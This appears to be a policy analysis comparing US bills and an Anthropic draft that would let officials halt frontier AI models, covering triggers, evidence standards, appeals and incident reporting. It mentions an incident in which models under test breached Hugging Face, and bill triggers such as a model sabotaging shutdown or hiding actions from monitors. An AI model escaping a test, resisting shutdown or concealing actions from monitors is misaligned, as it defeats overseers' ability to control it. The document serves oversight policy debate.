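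The companies have the logs, the engineers and the ability to shut the models down. UK AISI stopped its hacking tests within an hour of an alert because it was running the models itself. But OpenAI's on-call staff had the same advantages on 27 June and advised that the test could continue.

In their proposals, CNAS, CSET and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy all want CAISI to do much of the technical work, and differ mainly over who should combine its findings with everyone else's. They say much less about who should order a halt, a question members of Congress took up in two bills.

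### The kill switch bill and the audit bill

U.S. House members introduced both bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the group behind the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would also require independent audits.

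| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Decision maker | Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA's director, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
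| Evidence | No stated standard of proof | A preliminary determination for a provisional order; a written finding, with its factual basis, for a final one |
| Duration | No stated limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable after a new finding |
| Appeal | Petition to DHS within 48 hours, with a decision due in five days; federal appeals court within 60 days | Request for a hearing within 10 days, with a decision due 30 days later; courts after a final order |
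| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, with up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
| Status | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026 | Referred to two House committees in July; Trahan proposed changes in November |

The Kill Switch Act covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut the system down. Officials could give an order after any of the following:

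- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

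Conduct other than unintended conduct can qualify without causing harm, so hiding a single action from a monitor could be enough. The order must be proportionate, and the mildest could suspend just one account. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records and confirm that it had complied. DHS would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work, so officials would not have to rely on an engineer's word that the model had stopped.

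In the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors presented the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face breach and the Fable 5 dispute, in which they complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill's text fits neither case well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test, which the bill exempts, and involved a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that an agent on the open internet has left the test, but OpenAI's lawyers would probably disagree. With Fable 5, officials were worried about what an attacker might do next, and it is doubtful that any incident covered by the bill had occurred.

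The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before anything had gone wrong. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from weapons assistance that is not publicly available, from cyberattacks or serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from the model evading control. Orders could also cover training and internal use, including of an unreleased research model like the one that did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

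In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order without a technical assessment. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent. At the hearing on the order, the Secretary would have to share all the information behind it and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. Anthropic would have welcomed that disclosure in June, when it complained that it had received no specific details.

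The company might still wait a long time for a judge. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, which could take 45 days. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, so the episode could have ended before any court reviewed the order. The Kill Switch Act would let a company go to the appeals court at once, but an order under it has no expiry date, so a slow court could prolong the halt.

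The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent another order like the one in June, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models, and a future Secretary could argue that this is different from an imminent catastrophic risk.

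The bill does provide for more technical advice. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor and give the auditor unredacted records. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The under secretary could require a new assessment after a serious incident. In a crisis, officials could then call an outside auditor who already knew the company's systems, although the company would be paying that auditor.

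*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises how little the bill does to set up the under secretary's office, which would implement it. It also notes that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it. A developer that learned to train dangerous models with less computing power could therefore escape the rules.

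Neither bill is close to becoming law. Lieu, elected House Democratic caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass his before the session ends. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed in August for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The FRONTIER Act is also disputed because, as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. Trahan proposed in November to keep state laws that give more protection, but had not published the revised text by the end of the month. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate bill, which Semafor described as the only one with a viable chance of passing before 2027.

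### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's outline

In June, in the same week that the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models, the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic wanted the rules to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI development.

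Anthropic later circulated a narrower bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) lists the qualifying dangers as biological weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's controls. The list does not include AI that speeds up AI development.

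These thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge before a model is taken offline, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue an order and the company can argue afterwards. Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would report imminent dangers to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, as auditors would under the FRONTIER Act, but they would only have to register with the department, not obtain a licence.

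There is a good argument for involving a judge. In June, officials relied partly on a technical claim they had not put in writing, and a judge would have asked to see it. American courts can also issue temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases. But a judge would know even less about AI than the officials, and would need an expert to explain why "fix this code" might be dangerous.

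Safety advocates attacked the draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. That would be true if the court procedure replaced powers such as export controls, which took effect in June before any judge had considered them. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that some advocates were "viscerally angry". Anthropic said a passage overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

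Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned the company's June proposals into legislative language, that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some newer ideas were not ready. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded, because people who circulate a bill show Congress what they would accept. This is a fair point about bargaining, since competitors are unlikely to ask for something stricter if the safety-minded company opens with a court requirement.

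Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Such a wait would slow development without anyone having to prove that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators inside a lab could also help during an incident, much as Harold Denton did once he reached Three Mile Island, because they could look at the logs and question the engineers themselves.

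David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules or the regulator to suit itself, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had defended the order against Fable 5, so he does not object to every government halt. His charge has some merit, since a company as rich as Anthropic can afford audits and withstand long waits more easily than a new competitor can. Neely makes a related point about the October draft, that companies tend to set standards they can meet. But motive is a poor guide to whether a rule is good. A better test would be to estimate how much the plan would burden each company and whether it would have stopped any of Anthropic's own models. If it would have delayed Mythos by three months and left small developers alone, the charge would look weak.

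### How much proof a fast order should need

In the first hours of an incident, officials will rarely be able to show that a disaster is likely. In the earlier worked example, a positive test raised the chance of danger from 2% to about 15.5%, which was above the 5% at which halting became worthwhile. A judge who required the danger to be more likely than not would still refuse to halt the model, while one who required only a real risk of catastrophe might agree. The word "imminent" does not settle how likely the danger must be, because a danger can be close in time and still improbable.

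The FRONTIER Act sensibly requires less evidence for a provisional order than for a final one, but 45 days is a long time to rely on a preliminary determination when testers can learn a lot in an afternoon. A legislator could add more steps, such as a six-hour pause on slight evidence, a one-week pause after an independent test, and a one-month pause only after a hearing.

Researchers could test how much Anthropic's court requirement would matter by giving the same ten case files to a group of judges and a group of officials. The files should include Amazon's report on Fable 5 and some invented cases with known answers. If the judges halted nearly the same models as the officials within three or four hours, the requirement would reduce safety only slightly. If the judges took two days or asked for proof that nobody could have had yet, the requirement's critics would be right.

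### Secret evidence and outside checks

People who want security agencies in charge assume that classified evidence will often be decisive. The best example from 2026 is the reported suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the Fable 5 jailbreak. Outsiders still cannot check whether that suspicion is correct.

CSET accepts that the government may want to keep some new AI capabilities secret while it works out a response, but warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding between countries. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would publish final orders, with redactions, but would not have to publish provisional ones, so customers could lose a model for six weeks without an official explanation.

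A small group of independent experts with clearances could review the classified evidence after each halt order and publish how often it changed the decision. If it changed one decision in 20, a civilian institute could make the technical judgment publicly and ask the NSA for help when needed. The case for putting the security agencies in charge would be much stronger if it changed 12 in 20.

### Acting too late or too soon

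Supporters of a kill switch worry most about delay, and can cite OpenAI's decision to let its test continue two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. People who distrust emergency powers can cite the mistaken evacuation advice at Three Mile Island. Neither example shows whether delay or mistaken intervention is more common.

The two mistakes also leave different evidence. When officials wait too long, everyone can see the damage. When they halt a harmless model, its users lose access to it, and nobody can be sure what would have happened without the halt. An agency that officials and the press judge only by visible disasters will probably halt models too often, while a company that sees its lost sales every day will probably do so too rarely.

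A record of every serious alarm, including those that led to no action, would help. Investigators could note what officials believed at the time and what losses a halt caused or would have caused. Testers could then rerun the same model in a sealed copy of the original setting, perhaps 200 times, to estimate how dangerous it had been. The estimate would be rough because models may behave differently in a test, but 50 such cases would still be much better evidence than two memorable ones.

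Until that record exists, it is safer to make orders easy to reverse. Orders under the Kill Switch Act are hard to reverse because they do not expire and DHS can reject a petition by not answering it within five days. The FRONTIER Act is better because it requires each order to state the conditions for lifting it.

### Reporting to an agency that can punish

A company may be less candid with an agency that can shut down its product. Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS would receive incident reports, issue orders and impose fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would receive reports, the Secretary would issue orders and the attorney general would sue for penalties, but one department would still handle both reports and orders. Ben Murphy warned after the Fable 5 order that it could discourage openness, and the same concern applies to both acts.

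Voluntary reporting has not made companies fully candid either. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering its own role, although no law required it to. But Anthropic did not give Representative Casar the logs he requested, and no agency could make it do so. Whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory, companies have some reason to report an incident if they expect someone else to reveal it first. Auditors with access to unredacted records would make such outside disclosure more likely.

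Lawmakers could also give the jobs of studying incidents and punishing companies to different agencies. US pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. An AI company could report near-misses to the Commerce Department's testing centre on similar terms, while a different department held the power to halt a model. Companies would still have to report serious continuing dangers directly to the department that could order a halt, and they might be tempted to describe such a danger as a near-miss.

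Auditors could measure how candidly companies report incidents. For example, auditors with full access to a company's logs might find 40 incidents in a year, of which the company had reported 30. If the company reported only 10 out of 40 after Congress gave the recipient of the reports power to halt models, the new power would probably be discouraging reporting. The audits would have to start before the law changed so that the two rates could be compared.
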